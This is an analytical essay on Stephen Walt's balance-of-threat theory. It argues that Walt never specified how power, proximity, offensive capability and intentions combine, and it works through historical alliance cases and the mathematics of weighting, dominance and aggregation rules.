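# The missing aggregation rule in balance-of-threat theory

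## Walt's four sources of threat and the rule he left out

In international relations, balance-of-threat theory seeks to explain how states choose their allies. Stephen Walt, an American political scientist, proposed it in an article, *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), and expanded it into a book, *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states ally against the state that threatens them most, which need not be the most powerful one. He identified four sources of threat: aggregate power, proximity, offensive capability and aggressive intentions. Walt explained what each source includes and the direction of its effect, but he gave no rule for combining them. By the 1990s, critics had focused on this omission.

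### From power to threat

Walt was revising the work of Kenneth Waltz, his teacher at Berkeley, who had argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states balance against power. Waltz reasoned that without a world government, each state has to look after its own safety. A state that grows much stronger than the rest is a danger to them whatever its leaders promise, because nobody can enforce those promises. Schweller, in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), quotes Waltz's remark that excessive power "elicits the opposition of others". So secondary states with a free choice join the weaker side, because the stronger side is the one that can hurt them and the weaker side has more reason to value their help.

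Balancing means allying with others against the state that poses the danger, and bandwagoning means allying with that state, perhaps to appease it or to share in its winnings. A state can also balance without allies by building up its own forces. Defense Priorities (2024), an American think tank, distinguishes this internal balancing from external balancing, which works through alliances. Walt writes about external balancing. He thought it was usually safer than bandwagoning, because a state that joins the dominant power must trust that power to remain friendly, while a state that joins the weaker side has partners who could not easily dominate it.

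Much of American policy depended on whether states normally balance against a threat or bandwagon with it. If they bandwagon, a small defeat anywhere can set off a series of defections, so a great power has to defend positions of no value in themselves. An aggressor facing states that balance makes enemies as it advances, and its rivals can defend only the places that matter. Walt observed that American officials had mostly assumed bandwagoning, and that they justified the long war in Vietnam partly by the fear that allies elsewhere would desert the United States if it withdrew. He found that balancing is far more common.

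Walt agreed with Waltz on that much, but the record of whom states had balanced against bothered him. In a 2024 interview, Fletcher Security Review's *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism*, he recalled a puzzle that had held him up while he was working on his dissertation. The United States was by far the strongest country throughout the Cold War, so if states balanced against power, they should have allied against it. Instead, most of the rich and capable countries, including Britain, France, West Germany and Japan, allied with it, while the Soviet Union had only Eastern Europe and a scattering of poor states.

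The two world wars followed the same pattern as the Cold War. In the First World War, by figures Walt used, Britain, France and Russia began with 27.9 percent of the world's industrial production, against 19.2 percent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia dropped out and the United States came in, the Allied share rose to 51.7 percent. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defence by about 4.5 to 1. Coalitions this lopsided are hard to reconcile with the idea that states simply join the weaker side. Walt still held that states balance, but against threat rather than power alone, with power as one ingredient of threat.

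### What counts under each source

Aggregate power is a state's total stock of resources: its population, industry, armed forces and technology. The list in Wikipedia's *Balance of threat* also includes latent power, meaning resources that a state could turn into military strength but has not yet. The more of these resources a state has, the more harm it could do. Walt connected this point to the American diplomat George Kennan and the columnist Walter Lippmann, who wanted above all to keep the industrial regions of Europe and Asia out of a single rival's hands. Even this factor, the most tangible of the four, combines several measures. Defense Priorities describes an index of power built from six indicators, and somebody had to decide how to merge them before anyone could rank states on power.

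Proximity matters because states find it harder to project force over long distances. When Germans complained before 1914 about the attention the British press gave to their growing navy, the British replied that Germany's coasts were near and Brazil's were remote. Kautilya, the ancient Indian writer on statecraft, had already advised a conquering king to regard the ruler next door as an enemy and the ruler on the enemy's far side as a friend. Walt noted that neighbours, unlike distant states, also have borders to quarrel over.

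Offensive capability is the ability to threaten another state's territory or sovereignty at an acceptable cost. Walt separated it from aggregate power because a large economy does not automatically produce an invasion force. Two states with equal resources can differ greatly in offensive capability if one spends on large mobile armies and the other on fortifications, or if one must cross a sea to attack. The military technology of the period can also favour the attacker or the defender. Walt again uses the example of Germany's battle fleet, which could reach Britain and helped push Britain towards Germany's opponents.

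Aggressive intentions are the hardest of the four sources to observe, and including them took Walt furthest from Waltz. In Walt's account, states respond to the aims they perceive in another state. He pointed to Libya under Muammar Qaddafi, which had modest resources but drew economic sanctions from many states and direct military action from the United States and France. He also used intentions to explain why the alliance against Germany and Japan held together until both surrendered unconditionally. If only power mattered, he reasoned, the partners should have drifted apart much earlier, once it was clear that the Axis would lose and that they would be the strongest states left.

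Walt's four sources of threat overlap. Offensive capability is partly a form of aggregate power and partly a matter of proximity, since an army that can threaten a neighbour may be no danger to a country an ocean away. A government that builds an invasion force also gives its neighbours evidence of its intentions. A new armoured division near a border can therefore raise a state's rating on two or three of the sources at once. Walt did not add up the ratings, but anyone who does has to decide whether this is double counting or an accurate measure of the threat.

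### A function without a formula

In an interview with the Yale Journal of International Affairs, YJIA's *Balancing Threat*, Walt said that the degree to which a state threatens others "is a function of four factors". Taken literally, the phrase gives:

Threat = f(power, proximity, offensive capability, intentions)

Here f is the procedure that combines the four ratings into one level of threat. The formula must also specify which state is judging the threat, because proximity is a distance between two particular states and intentions are what one government believes about another. The Soviet Union in 1950 therefore posed a different threat to Norway than to Brazil, and threats have to be ranked separately for each state choosing allies.

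Walt did partly constrain f. He introduced the factors with the qualification "other things being equal", which means that if two states match on three factors and differ on the fourth, the one with more of the fourth is more threatening. In mathematical terms, f is increasing in each of its arguments. Several different rules satisfy this condition, including a plain sum of the four ratings, a product of four positive ratings, and a sum in which intentions count ten times as much as any other factor. These rules can rank two states differently whenever each state is ahead on at least one factor.

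Walt does not give an aggregation rule, which is a stated procedure for turning ratings on several factors into one overall rating or ranking. Teachers use one whenever they work out a final grade. Suppose one student scores 90 on coursework and 60 on the exam, and another scores 70 and 75. If the exam counts for 60 percent, the second student comes out ahead, 73 to 72. If it counts for 40 percent, the first student does, 78 to 72. Both weightings reward higher marks on both parts, so a teacher who announced only that coursework and exams "both matter" would not have told the class which of these students ranks higher.

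Governments in Western Europe faced the same problem during the Cold War. The United States was ahead on aggregate power. The Soviet Union was ahead on proximity and, as Walt saw it, on offensive capability and aggressive intentions. In the Fletcher Security Review interview, he said that these factors, taken together, explained why the United States was such a popular ally. That judgment is sensible, and most historians would share it, but "taken together" stands in for the unspecified f. If aggregate power is given enough weight, the same four ratings make the United States the greater threat, which is roughly the answer Walt had set out to avoid.

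Walt acknowledged leaving this open. In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999), a critique of Walt and several of his contemporaries, Legro and Moravcsik quote page 22 of his book, where he writes that "one cannot determine a priori" (before looking at the case) which of the four sources will matter most in a particular case.

Walt's sentence can be read in two ways. On the milder reading, a fixed rule could exist even though the leading factor changes from case to case. If the rule multiplies the factors, for example, a change in intentions makes little difference when a state has almost no power and a great deal when it has plenty. On the harsher reading, there is no fixed rule, and the weights themselves change from case to case. That would be much worse for prediction, because a scholar could work out exactly how the four factors had combined in 1914 or 1949 and learn nothing reliable about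 the next alliance.

Walt's own remarks do not settle the shape of f either. In the 2024 interview, he said that a powerful state is a worry, more so if it is nearby, and more so again if its forces look designed for conquest. He also said that a state that is near and powerful becomes still more threatening if it has highly revisionist ambitions, meaning that it wants to overturn the existing order. This suggests that the factors amplify one another, as in a product. His example of Libya is easier to explain with a sum. Libya had modest resources but drew a hostile response largely because of its perceived aims, and in a sum a very high rating on intentions can make up for a low one on power. Walt did not offer either remark as a formula, and the two suggest different rules.

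### Which state, and how threatening

The missing rule leaves open which state is the most threatening and how threatening it is. These questions are easy to confuse, but a ranking of states answers only the first. Answering the second requires an amount of threat, or at least a threshold above which a threat counts as serious.

Walt claims that states ally against the greatest threat, so his theory cannot be used to predict whom a state will join or oppose until someone has identified that threat. Whether an alliance counts as balancing or bandwagoning also depends on how the threats are ranked. When West Germany joined the American alliance, it sided with the more powerful party, which Schweller would call bandwagoning. Measured by threat, it balanced, provided that the Soviet Union was the greater threat. The same treaty can therefore count for or against the proposition that states usually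 balance, depending on a ranking that Walt supplied by judgment. That judgment must rest on evidence other than the treaty, because if an analyst infers that Moscow was the greater threat from the fact that Bonn allied against it, no alliance could count against the theory.

A ranking requires less of f than a full measurement. Whether the Soviet Union scores 80 and the United States 40, or 80 and 79, the Soviet Union ranks first and the theory predicts the same alliance. Two analysts with different rules can agree on every such prediction as long as those rules rank the same state first.

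The amount of threat affects whether a state allies at all. Finland and Sweden stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War but joined after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Few would dispute that Moscow was their greatest threat in both periods. In the Fletcher Security Review interview, Walt attributes their decision to join to Russia looking more dangerous and more willing to take risks, although it was no more powerful than the Soviet Union had been. His explanation depends on the level of threat, which a ranking of threats doesn't capture.

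Walt's own definitions also require some sense of how much threat a state or coalition poses. *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991), a review essay on his book, reproduces his definition of an imbalance of threat, which exists when the most threatening state or coalition is "significantly more dangerous" than the next. To apply that definition, an analyst has to know which is the most threatening, which comes second, and how wide the gap is.

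## How Walt ranked threats in actual cases

Walt had no formula for combining the four sources of threat, but he still had to decide which state was the greatest threat in dozens of cases. He read the diplomatic history of each alliance, using the four sources as a guide to what to look for, and worked out whom the members feared and why. He then checked whether they had allied against that state or with it. He mostly relied on the leaders he was studying to weigh the sources, since they had usually decided for themselves which danger was worst.

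Inferring the ranking from what leaders said and did works reasonably well for classifying past alliances. If Pakistan's rulers said at the time that they feared India more than the Soviet Union, and acted on it, nobody needs weights to establish that. But a forecaster cannot use this method to predict whom Pakistan will fear in ten years, because its leaders have not formed that ranking yet. The forecaster has only ratings on Walt's four factors, with no weights for combining them.

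### The studies of 1987 and 1988

*The Origins of Alliances* covers the Middle East from the Baghdad Pact of 1955, a defence treaty linking Iraq, Turkey, Iran, Pakistan and Britain, to the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel. Walt defined an alliance as any formal or informal arrangement for security cooperation between two or more states. He identified 36 alliances, which gave him 86 national decisions to explain because each member decides for itself whether to join. He asked whether each state was balancing or bandwagoning, and whether shared ideology, foreign aid or a partner's manipulation of its domestic politics explained the choice better.

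Slantchev (2001) summarizes Walt's findings in a detailed review of *The Origins of Alliances*. External threats were the most frequent cause of alliances, and balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. States that bandwagoned tended to be small or to lack useful allies, and they hoped the threatening power would moderate its aims. Ideology had a modest effect, and foreign aid had little effect of its own. The superpowers chose partners to balance each other, but regional states were indifferent to that contest and allied against threats from within the region.

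That last finding is about the closest the study comes to a weight. Nearby governments worried more about Egypt and Iraq than about either superpower, though both were far weaker. Proximity evidently mattered a lot, but it is hard to separate from intentions here because the neighbours were also trying to dominate or overthrow each other. The totals also need some caution, since the 86 decisions came from a small group of governments over 24 years and are not fully independent, and each depends on Walt's reading of somebody's motives.

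Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) extends the approach to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. He compared his theory with Waltz's and the bandwagoning view, which both rely only on capabilities, and concluded that his own explained the four countries' choices better.

Walt's evidence about motives varies in quality. Some of it predates the alliance in question, such as the Shah of Iran telling American officials during the Second World War that he wanted their help against a growing Soviet threat, about a decade before Iran joined the Baghdad Pact. Other evidence dates from after the alliance was formed. President Ayub Khan of Pakistan attributed his country's search for allies to India's hostility, but he did so in a 1967 memoir, when he had good reason to present his choices as forced on him.

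India provides the most useful comparison in the article. China was about as large and as close in the mid-1950s as it was in 1962, but for most of the years between, Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, pursued friendship with Beijing and did not expect it to attack in force. When China attacked in 1962, India begged the United States to intervene. Over the next few years it received $92 million in American arms and $130 million in Soviet arms. An analyst who had ranked China high on power and proximity alone would have been wrong about Indian policy for years, until the attack.

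### What decided five cases

Walt built his theory on the Cold War in Europe. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent, and the United States also led at sea, in the air and in deliverable atomic weapons. By the 1980s, the American-led coalition had more than three times the Soviet coalition's national product and nearly twice its population. Walt's Foreign Policy column *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026) lists the three sources of threat on which Moscow led: the Soviet Union was next door to many medium-sized powers, had a large army built for taking territory, and had leaders openly committed to spreading communism.

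It is impossible to say which of the three factors was decisive, because any two might have been enough without the third. The factors were also not independent. According to Slantchev, Walt traced the Soviet Union's offensive doctrine partly to its geography, because it might have to fight on more than one front. Still, Walt could plausibly have predicted the outcome of this case. The distances and the size of the Red Army were clear in 1945, and he would only have needed to commit to the view that American wealth did not outweigh them.

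The aftermath of the Cold War is harder for Walt to explain. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, leaving the United States with no equal, yet its allies stayed. Walt gives four reasons: institutional inertia, a wish to hedge against uncertainty, the favorable terms of American protection, and the United States directing its worst impulses elsewhere. Only the last is about threat. The others are reasons to stay in an existing alliance, and they would apply even if the four threat ratings had shifted quite a lot.

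In the Arab world, alignments changed much faster. In 1955 Syria and Saudi Arabia feared Iraq and its Baghdad Pact, and they aligned with Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt. By 1957 Saudi Arabia and Jordan had abandoned Egypt for Iraq. Walt argued that success had made Nasser a greater threat to his neighbours than Iraq was. Geography had not changed, and Israel had just beaten Egypt's army in the Sinai, but Nasser had gained prestige and become better able to turn other rulers' subjects against them. This threatened rulers more than territory, and it could plausibly be classed as aggregate power, offensive capability or aggressive intentions.

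An observer in 1955 might have guessed that a dominant Egypt would alarm its neighbours, but would have needed some way of comparing Egypt with Iraq to pick 1957 as the year Egypt became the greater threat. The United States complicated that comparison by promising aid to Middle Eastern governments that resisted communism. Later events suggest that ambition mattered. After its defeat by Israel in 1967, Egypt gave up its bid to lead the Arab world, and the Arab states formed an effective alliance against Israel in 1973. But the defeat had also wrecked much of Egypt's army, which gave its neighbours another reason to feel less threatened.

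Iran, in the 1988 article, is the case for which Walt made a forecast. The early history fits his theory well. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran after the British and Americans had left, and Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, first tried conciliation, offering Moscow an oil agreement and bringing three members of the communist Tudeh Party into his cabinet. He dismissed them in October 1946, before Washington had promised him much. The government that took power after the 1979 revolution broke this pattern by turning against the United States, the more distant superpower. Walt attributed this mainly to domestic politics and ideology. He predicted that as revolutionary fervour faded, the Soviet Union's proximity should push Iran back towards at least amicable relations with the United States.

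In the next note of *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Walt observes that Iran had responded to an American naval build-up in the Persian Gulf by expanding its ties with the Soviet Union, as his theory would predict. This claim and the forecast are each reasonable, and both can be true if the fleet is temporary and the border is permanent. Together, though, they would let the theory explain a tilt toward either superpower, since Walt does not say how to weigh an American fleet against a Soviet border. Iran and the United States remained hostile, but the forecast never got a fair test because the Soviet Union collapsed three years later.

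The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 appears to support balance-of-threat theory. In the Fletcher Security Review interview, Walt said it included 30-odd countries with a combined economy about a hundred times Iraq's. His earlier work offered an explanation for its size. The political scientist William Riker had argued that coalitions should grow no larger than they need to be to win, and Walt replied in 1988 that states facing an especially dangerous rival may welcome extra members.

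Iraq's army had been large, and close to Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, throughout the 1980s, but the coalition formed only after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Iraq's conduct therefore decided the case, and by then the danger was obvious without a rule for combining the factors. It is harder to explain why distant states joined. Britain sent troops, but Iraq can hardly have been a greater threat to Britain itself than the Soviet Union was in 1990. Britain's decision makes sense if Iraq had become dangerous enough to be worth stopping, or if Britain cared about oil and the principle that states may not annex their neighbours, but it does not follow from the claim that states ally against whoever threatens them most.

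Sweden and Finland come closest to isolating a single source of threat. In 2022 Russia was no nearer to them than before, and much of its army was fighting in Ukraine, which leaves the aggressive intentions that Walt stressed as the explanation for their turn to NATO. Walt could have predicted beforehand that a more aggressive Russia should push both countries towards NATO. But Russia had already invaded Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014, and although both countries drew closer to NATO after Crimea, neither joined. His theory doesn't specify how aggressive Russia had to become before they would join, so it can't distinguish 2014 from 2022.

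Perceived intentions changed shortly before India, the Gulf coalition and the Nordic countries acted, but this doesn't show that intentions weigh the most. Distance never changes and power usually changes slowly, so when a government switches policy within a year or two, the most recent change will nearly always be in perceived intentions. A factor that stays constant can have an enormous weight and still explain no sudden realignments. Learning the weights would require comparing many states that differ on all four sources of threat at once, and Walt's case histories were not designed for that.

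### The nearest thing to a rule

Walt came closest to a rule in the preface to the 1990 paperback edition of his book, where he wrote that intentions will matter more when capabilities are nearly equal and geography gives no clear guidance. One can turn this into a procedure that compares potential threats on power, offensive capability and proximity, then considers intentions if the result is close.

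The preface limits intentions to breaking ties, which has the merit of being a testable restriction. Canada's case suggests that it is wrong. The United States is vastly stronger than any other state near Canada, shares a very long land border with it, and could invade it more easily than anyone else could. Capabilities and geography therefore leave no tie for intentions to break, and Canada should have treated the United States as its greatest threat throughout the Cold War. Instead, it joined the American alliance. Walt would reasonably reply that American aims towards Canada were benign, but that would mean intentions can override the other three sources of threat, and the preface describes only how they settle close cases.

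The cumulative version that Walt gave the Fletcher Security Review accounts for Canada only if benign intentions can cancel out everything else, and he did not go that far. In 1988 he conceded that a balance of threats would be hard to measure, but pointed out that a balance of power is also hard to measure. He was right, but better measurement would not supply the missing rule, because even four perfect ratings would still need to be combined.

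### The United States and China since 2025

By 2026 Walt cited Canada as a state that had begun to move away from the United States. In January, Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the countries caught between great powers could combine instead of competing for favour. Carney had just announced a strategic partnership in Beijing. Walt asked whether formerly friendly states were finally starting to balance against the United States, and wrote that if they were, it would be entirely because of the Trump administration's conduct. He listed its designs on Canada, Greenland and Panama, its use of tariffs as a weapon, its military action against more than half a dozen countries, and its threats of force against Denmark, an ally.

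This whole argument rests on intentions. The United States had not moved closer to anybody, and Walt does not claim that it had become stronger. In the column, he summarizes the theory in terms of power, geography and perceived intentions, and offensive capability appears only in the Soviet example. He also calls states with highly revisionist ambitions "especially dangerous", particularly when they want other people's territory. He seems to give intentions more weight, though he does not say how much more.

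Other writers supply their own rule. A 2026 Taipei Times commentary on Carney's speech said the reaction to Trump was exactly what Walt's theory had predicted, and summarised the theory as the claim that states ally against countries that are "simultaneously mighty and hostile". Requiring both would exclude Libya, Walt's own example of a weak state that others treated as a threat.

These states have mostly not formed alliances in response. In *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, Walt reports that Canada wants to double its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade, that the European Union has signed trade deals with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur, and that Vietnam has expanded its military ties with Russia. Japan and South Korea secured lower tariffs by pledging investment in the American economy. Walt acknowledges that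 weaker states will put up with a bully if they depend on its market or face a greater threat from someone else. New trade deals are at best an early and ambiguous sign of balancing, since a government might want them only because tariffs have made the American market less attractive.

Walt also doubts that a vast coalition will form against the United States, because he considers it too strong and too favourably placed. In the original theory, aggregate power gives other states more reason to balance, but in this passage it protects the strong state from them. Both effects are plausible, since a strong state is more frightening and also harder to oppose. A rule for combining the four sources into a level of threat would therefore not be enough to predict how many countries will act on it. Reliability also affects how governments respond. Interviewed by Agrawal (2026) in *How to Navigate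 a Rogue America*, Walt argued that other governments would cooperate less with Washington because they could not be sure it would keep a deal. A government can have that doubt about a partner without expecting it to attack.

Walt told the Fletcher Security Review in 2024 that China's neighbours were reacting partly to its growing power and partly to its behaviour under Xi Jinping, including signs that it wanted to alter the status quo. Power and perceived ambition rose together, so the case does not show how much each contributed. In *Hedging on Hegemony* (2025) he judged that a Chinese bid to dominate Asia would probably fail, and advised Washington to help its Asian partners balance. By May 2026 he was less confident. According to the summary of his column *Chinese Hegemony Might Be Happening* (2026), there had always been reasons to doubt the possibility of Chinese hegemony "until now".

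Based only on Walt's four sources of threat, a stronger and more ambitious China should provoke more balancing, which should make hegemony harder for it to achieve. If its chances have improved, something must be keeping its neighbours from balancing effectively. One of Walt's conditions for bandwagoning is a lack of useful allies. Whether Tokyo, Seoul and Hanoi lack them depends on how far they can count on Washington as well as on how much they fear Beijing.

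## What four ratings can settle without weights

Walt's four sources of threat are enough to rank some pairs of states, even without an aggregation rule. Before 1914, Germany was stronger than Brazil, closer to Britain, better equipped to attack it and more openly ambitious, so Britain could judge Germany the greater threat without weighting the four sources.

This is an example of dominance, in which one case is at least as high as another on every factor and higher on at least one, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. Dominance follows from Walt's claim that more of any one source means more threat, other things being equal. If we raise Brazil's four ratings to Germany's one at a time, only one factor changes at each step, so by Walt's claim the threat grows every time. His claim doesn't cover pairs in which each case is higher than the other on some factor, and his theory as it stands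 makes no prediction about them.

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove the same limit for indices that combine several ratings into one weighted sum. One case outranks another under every possible set of weights only if it dominates. If one state leads on three factors and its rival leads on the fourth, an analyst can rank the rival higher by putting all the weight on the fourth. Even if the rival's lead is tiny, the ranking remains undecided until someone restricts the weights.

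Dominance has the advantage of needing very little measurement. Foster and colleagues point out that it still holds after any renumbering of a scale that keeps the ratings in the same order. An analyst can therefore say that Moscow was more hostile than Washington without saying how much more, which is useful because nobody has a unit for aggressive intentions.

### How often dominance applies

Suppose the four ratings are unrelated and ties never happen. In any pair of states, each state then has an even chance of being higher on any given factor, and a 1 in 16 chance of being higher on all four. Either state could be the higher one, so dominance ranks 2 pairs in 16, or 1 in 8. Without weights, the theory can't rank the other seven.

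Walt also needs to compare more than two states at a time, because he predicts that states ally against the greatest threat they face. With n candidates and unrelated ratings, the chance that the same state ranks highest on all four factors is n × (1/n)⁴, or 1/n³. That is 1 in 27 for three candidates and 1 in 125 for five.

Dominance can order more pairs when the factors are correlated, as real factors often are. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) studied the United Nations' Human Development Index, which averages ratings for health, education and income. If these three factors were unrelated, dominance would order a quarter of all pairs. In the 2004 data for 177 countries, it ordered 10,875 of 15,576 pairs, or 69.8 percent, because richer countries also tend to be healthier and better educated.

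Kendall's tau measures the correlation between two factors, from −1 when they order every pair in opposite ways to 1 when they always agree. With two factors, dominance orders exactly (tau + 1)/2 of the pairs, which is half of them if the factors are unrelated. With more than two factors, dominance orders at most (tau + 1)/2 of the pairs, where tau is the lowest value between any two of the factors.

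Two of Walt's sources of threat, aggregate power and offensive capability, surely go together, since rich and populous states can afford large armies. But there is no general reason for strong or hostile states to be nearby. If proximity is unrelated to even one of the other three sources, dominance can order at most half of all pairs, however closely the others are correlated.

The comparisons that governments care about are probably harder than average, because easy ones, such as whether the Soviet Union or Luxembourg was more dangerous to Norway in 1950, have obvious answers. Among the ten countries with the highest Human Development Index scores, dominance ordered only 4 of 45 pairs, because the countries had similar scores and nearly every one was ahead of the others on something. Rival threats are likely to follow the same pattern. The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis*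 also warns that dominance is rare in practice.

Dominance works better for comparing the same state at two dates, because most of the ratings stay the same. Without any weights, Walt's theory implies that Iraq became more threatening when it seized Kuwait, but it can't determine by how much, or whether Iraq had overtaken Iran.

### When only the order of importance is known

An analyst who can't put numbers on the weights may still be willing to rank them. Say that aggregate power matters most, followed by proximity, offensive capability and aggressive intentions. Call the weights w₁ to w₄, in that order, and let d₁ to d₄ be the first state's lead over the second on each factor, with a negative number where it trails. In a weighted sum, the first state's overall lead is:

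w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

The same quantity can be rearranged using running totals. Let D₁ be d₁, let D₂ be d₁ + d₂, and so on up to D₄, the sum of all four differences. Then the overall lead equals:

(w₁ − w₂)D₁ + (w₂ − w₃)D₂ + (w₃ − w₄)D₃ + w₄D₄

None of the multipliers is negative, because each weight is at least as large as the next. If all four running totals are positive, the first state therefore ranks higher under every set of weights that respects the order. If any total is negative, some permitted set of weights ranks the second state higher. For instance, if D₂ is negative, the analyst can get this result by giving half the weight to each of the first two factors and none to the others.

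This is a special case of a result in Foster and colleagues. When the restrictions on the weights are simple inequalities, the permitted weights form a region with corners, and a ranking that holds at every corner holds throughout the region. When the order of the four factors by weight is known, the corners are all the weight on the first factor, half on each of the first two, a third on each of the first three, and a quarter on each of the four.

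Knowing the order of importance settles many more pairs than dominance alone. If the four differences are independent and come from the same symmetric distribution, their running totals form a four-step random walk. Such a walk has a 70/256 chance of staying above its starting point throughout, and the same chance of staying below. The order therefore settles 2 × 70/256 of all pairs, or about 55 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for dominance.

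The improvement requires more measurement, because running totals add points on one factor to points on another. It also requires knowing the factors' order of importance, which Walt never fixed.

### Western Europe's choice in numbers

The Cold War, Walt's original puzzle, shows how much precision a particular ranking needs. Here are invented ratings from 0 to 10, as a Western European government might have given them around 1950, in the order aggregate power, proximity, offensive capability and aggressive intentions:

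United States: (10, 2, 5, 1)

Soviet Union: (6, 9, 8, 8)

Neither state dominates. With equal weights, the Soviet Union averages 7.75 and the United States 4.5. Now let power have a weight of p, and share the rest equally among the other three sources. The scores become:

United States: 10p + (8/3)(1 − p)

Soviet Union: 6p + (25/3)(1 − p)

The United States and the Soviet Union are equally threatening when p is 17/29, or about 0.59. The Soviet Union is the greater threat when p is lower, and the United States is when p is higher. Waltz's theory, in which states balance against power alone, corresponds to a p of 1.

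The remaining weight need not be shared equally. If all of it goes to offensive capability, where the Soviet lead is smallest, the ranking flips once power's weight passes 0.43. If it all goes to proximity or to intentions, the ranking holds until 0.64. An analyst who gives power no more than 40 percent of the weight can therefore rank the Soviet Union first without deciding how to divide the rest.

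Others have used this kind of partial information for practical decisions. *Ranking with Partial Information* gives conditions for ranking two alternatives when the weights are only partly known, and applies these conditions to materials for containing nuclear waste. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, propose a way to choose which alternative weights to test.

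The order of importance is often enough for the Cold War ratings too. Four sources of threat can be ranked in 24 orders. In 16 of them, every running total points to the Soviet Union as the greater threat, so exact weights are unnecessary. The other 8 orders, which leave the question open, are the 6 that put power first and the 2 that put offensive capability first and power second. No order settles that the United States was the greater threat, because the Soviet Union always has the higher total when the weights are equal.

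If power does come first and an answer is still necessary, one option is to use the weights at the centre of the permitted region. *Multi-criteria analysis* describes a formula for this by the decision researchers Ward Edwards and Hutton Barron, which gives four factors weights of about 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. With these weights applied in Walt's order, the Soviet Union comes out narrowly ahead, 7.2 to 6.5. In simulations, the formula picked out the best option 75 to 85 percent of the time, and its mistakes were usually minor. That record is decent for shortlisting projects but less reassuring for a government choosing which great power to side with.

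The ratings are open to dispute, especially the 8 and the 1 for intentions, which a French communist in 1950 would not have accepted. But even if both states get the same rating for intentions, the Soviet Union still ranks first as long as power's weight stays below about 0.45 and the remaining weight is shared equally. Distance and the Red Army account for much of this result. Walt could defend his judgment about Western Europe without precise weights if he was willing to deny that power outweighs nearly everything else.

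### Rules other than a weighted sum

So far, the only thing in doubt has been the weights in a sum. Walt's unspecified function could also have a different shape. Take two more invented states, with ratings in the same order:

A = (10, 8, 8, 1)

B = (5, 6, 5, 5)

A is a powerful, well-armed neighbour with hardly any hostile aims. B is middling on everything. Different rules disagree about which of them is the greater threat:

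| Rule | How it works | A | B | Greater threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Add the ratings | 27 | 21 | A |
| Product | Multiply the ratings | 640 | 750 | B |
| Minimum | Take the lowest rating | 1 | 5 | B |
| Maximum | Take the highest rating | 10 | 6 | A |
| Gate on intentions | Require at least 3 on intentions, then add | Fails | 21 | B |
| Strict priority, power first | Compare power, and move to the next factor only in a tie | 10 | 5 | A |
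| Strict priority, intentions first | Compare intentions, and move to the next factor only in a tie | 1 | 5 | B |

The weighted sum is a compensatory rule, meaning that a high rating on one factor can make up for a low rating on another. A's 10 for power more than makes up for its 1 for intentions. The product also allows compensation, since doubling one positive rating cancels out halving another, but a very low rating reduces the result much more than it does in the sum because it multiplies all the other ratings.

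Under the minimum rule, a state is only as threatening as its weakest source of threat, so Libya, with its modest resources, would be a minor concern however hostile its leader was. Under the maximum rule, a distant and friendly state with a 10 for power would count as more threatening than a hostile neighbour with 9 on everything. Both rules also conflict with Walt's condition that more of any source means more threat. For example, under the minimum rule, raising A's power from 9 to 10 leaves its score at 1.

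A gate is a rule under which one factor must pass a minimum before the others count. The Taipei Times commentary summarises Walt's theory as saying that states oppose countries that are both mighty and hostile, which amounts to two gates. Gates also conflict with Walt's condition if it is read strictly, because a state below the minimum can double its army without becoming more threatening. Walt may not have meant it that strictly, since it is natural to think that a truly friendly neighbour's new tanks are no threat.

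Strict priority satisfies Walt's condition, but it makes the lower factors almost irrelevant. Exact ties are rare when ratings are precise, so a rule that puts power first is in practice a theory of power alone. Walt's 1990 preface avoids this by bringing in intentions when capabilities are *nearly* equal, but that can make the ranking circular. Suppose three equally distant states have power ratings of 10, 8 and 6 and intentions ratings of 1, 5 and 9, and that a gap of 2 in power counts as nearly equal. The second state outranks the first on intentions, and the third outranks the second for the same reason, but the first outranks the third on power because their gap is 4. There is then no greatest threat for anyone to ally against.

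### What the numbers on a rating mean

The product in the table put B ahead, 750 to 640, but that result depends on where the intentions scale begins. Suppose a second analyst judges both states the same way but numbers the intentions scale from 1 to 11 instead of from 0 to 10. A's rating becomes 2 and B's becomes 6. The products are now 1,280 for A and 900 for B, so A is the greater threat, even though neither state has changed its behaviour.

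A sum doesn't have this problem, because adding the same amount to both states leaves the gap between them unchanged. But a sum is sensitive to the length of the scale. If a third analyst rates intentions from 0 to 30, A's rating becomes 3 and B's becomes 15. The totals are then 29 and 31, and B moves ahead. Tripling both ratings doesn't change which product is larger. As Foster and colleagues note, stretching the factors by different amounts changes the implicit weights, even if the official ones stay the same.

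A product therefore needs a meaningful zero. Aggregate power has one, at least roughly, since a state can have no industry and no soldiers. Proximity is less clear, because an analyst has to convert distance into closeness, and subtracting the distance from some maximum gives different ratios from dividing a constant by the distance. Intentions are the hardest case, because zero might mean no hostile aims at all or just the intentions of the friendliest government in the sample.

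*An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (2024), which the Government Analysis Function wrote for the British civil service, warns against reading too much into such scales. Analysts commonly give the worst option 0 and the best 100. The differences between scores are then meaningful, but the ratios aren't, and an option that scores 0 may still have some of the quality being rated. Multiplying such ratings would treat an arbitrary zero as a fact about the state.

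The guide also points out that people often give a factor a high weight because it sounds important, even when the options hardly differ on it. It favors swing weighting, which compares how much it matters to go from the worst level to the best on one factor with how much the same move matters on another. "Intentions matter more than power" is incomplete because it doesn't specify how large a change in each is being compared. A change from friendship to a wish for conquest may well matter more than a 10 percent rise in industrial output, but that doesn't mean a slightly ruder foreign minister matters more than a doubling of the army.

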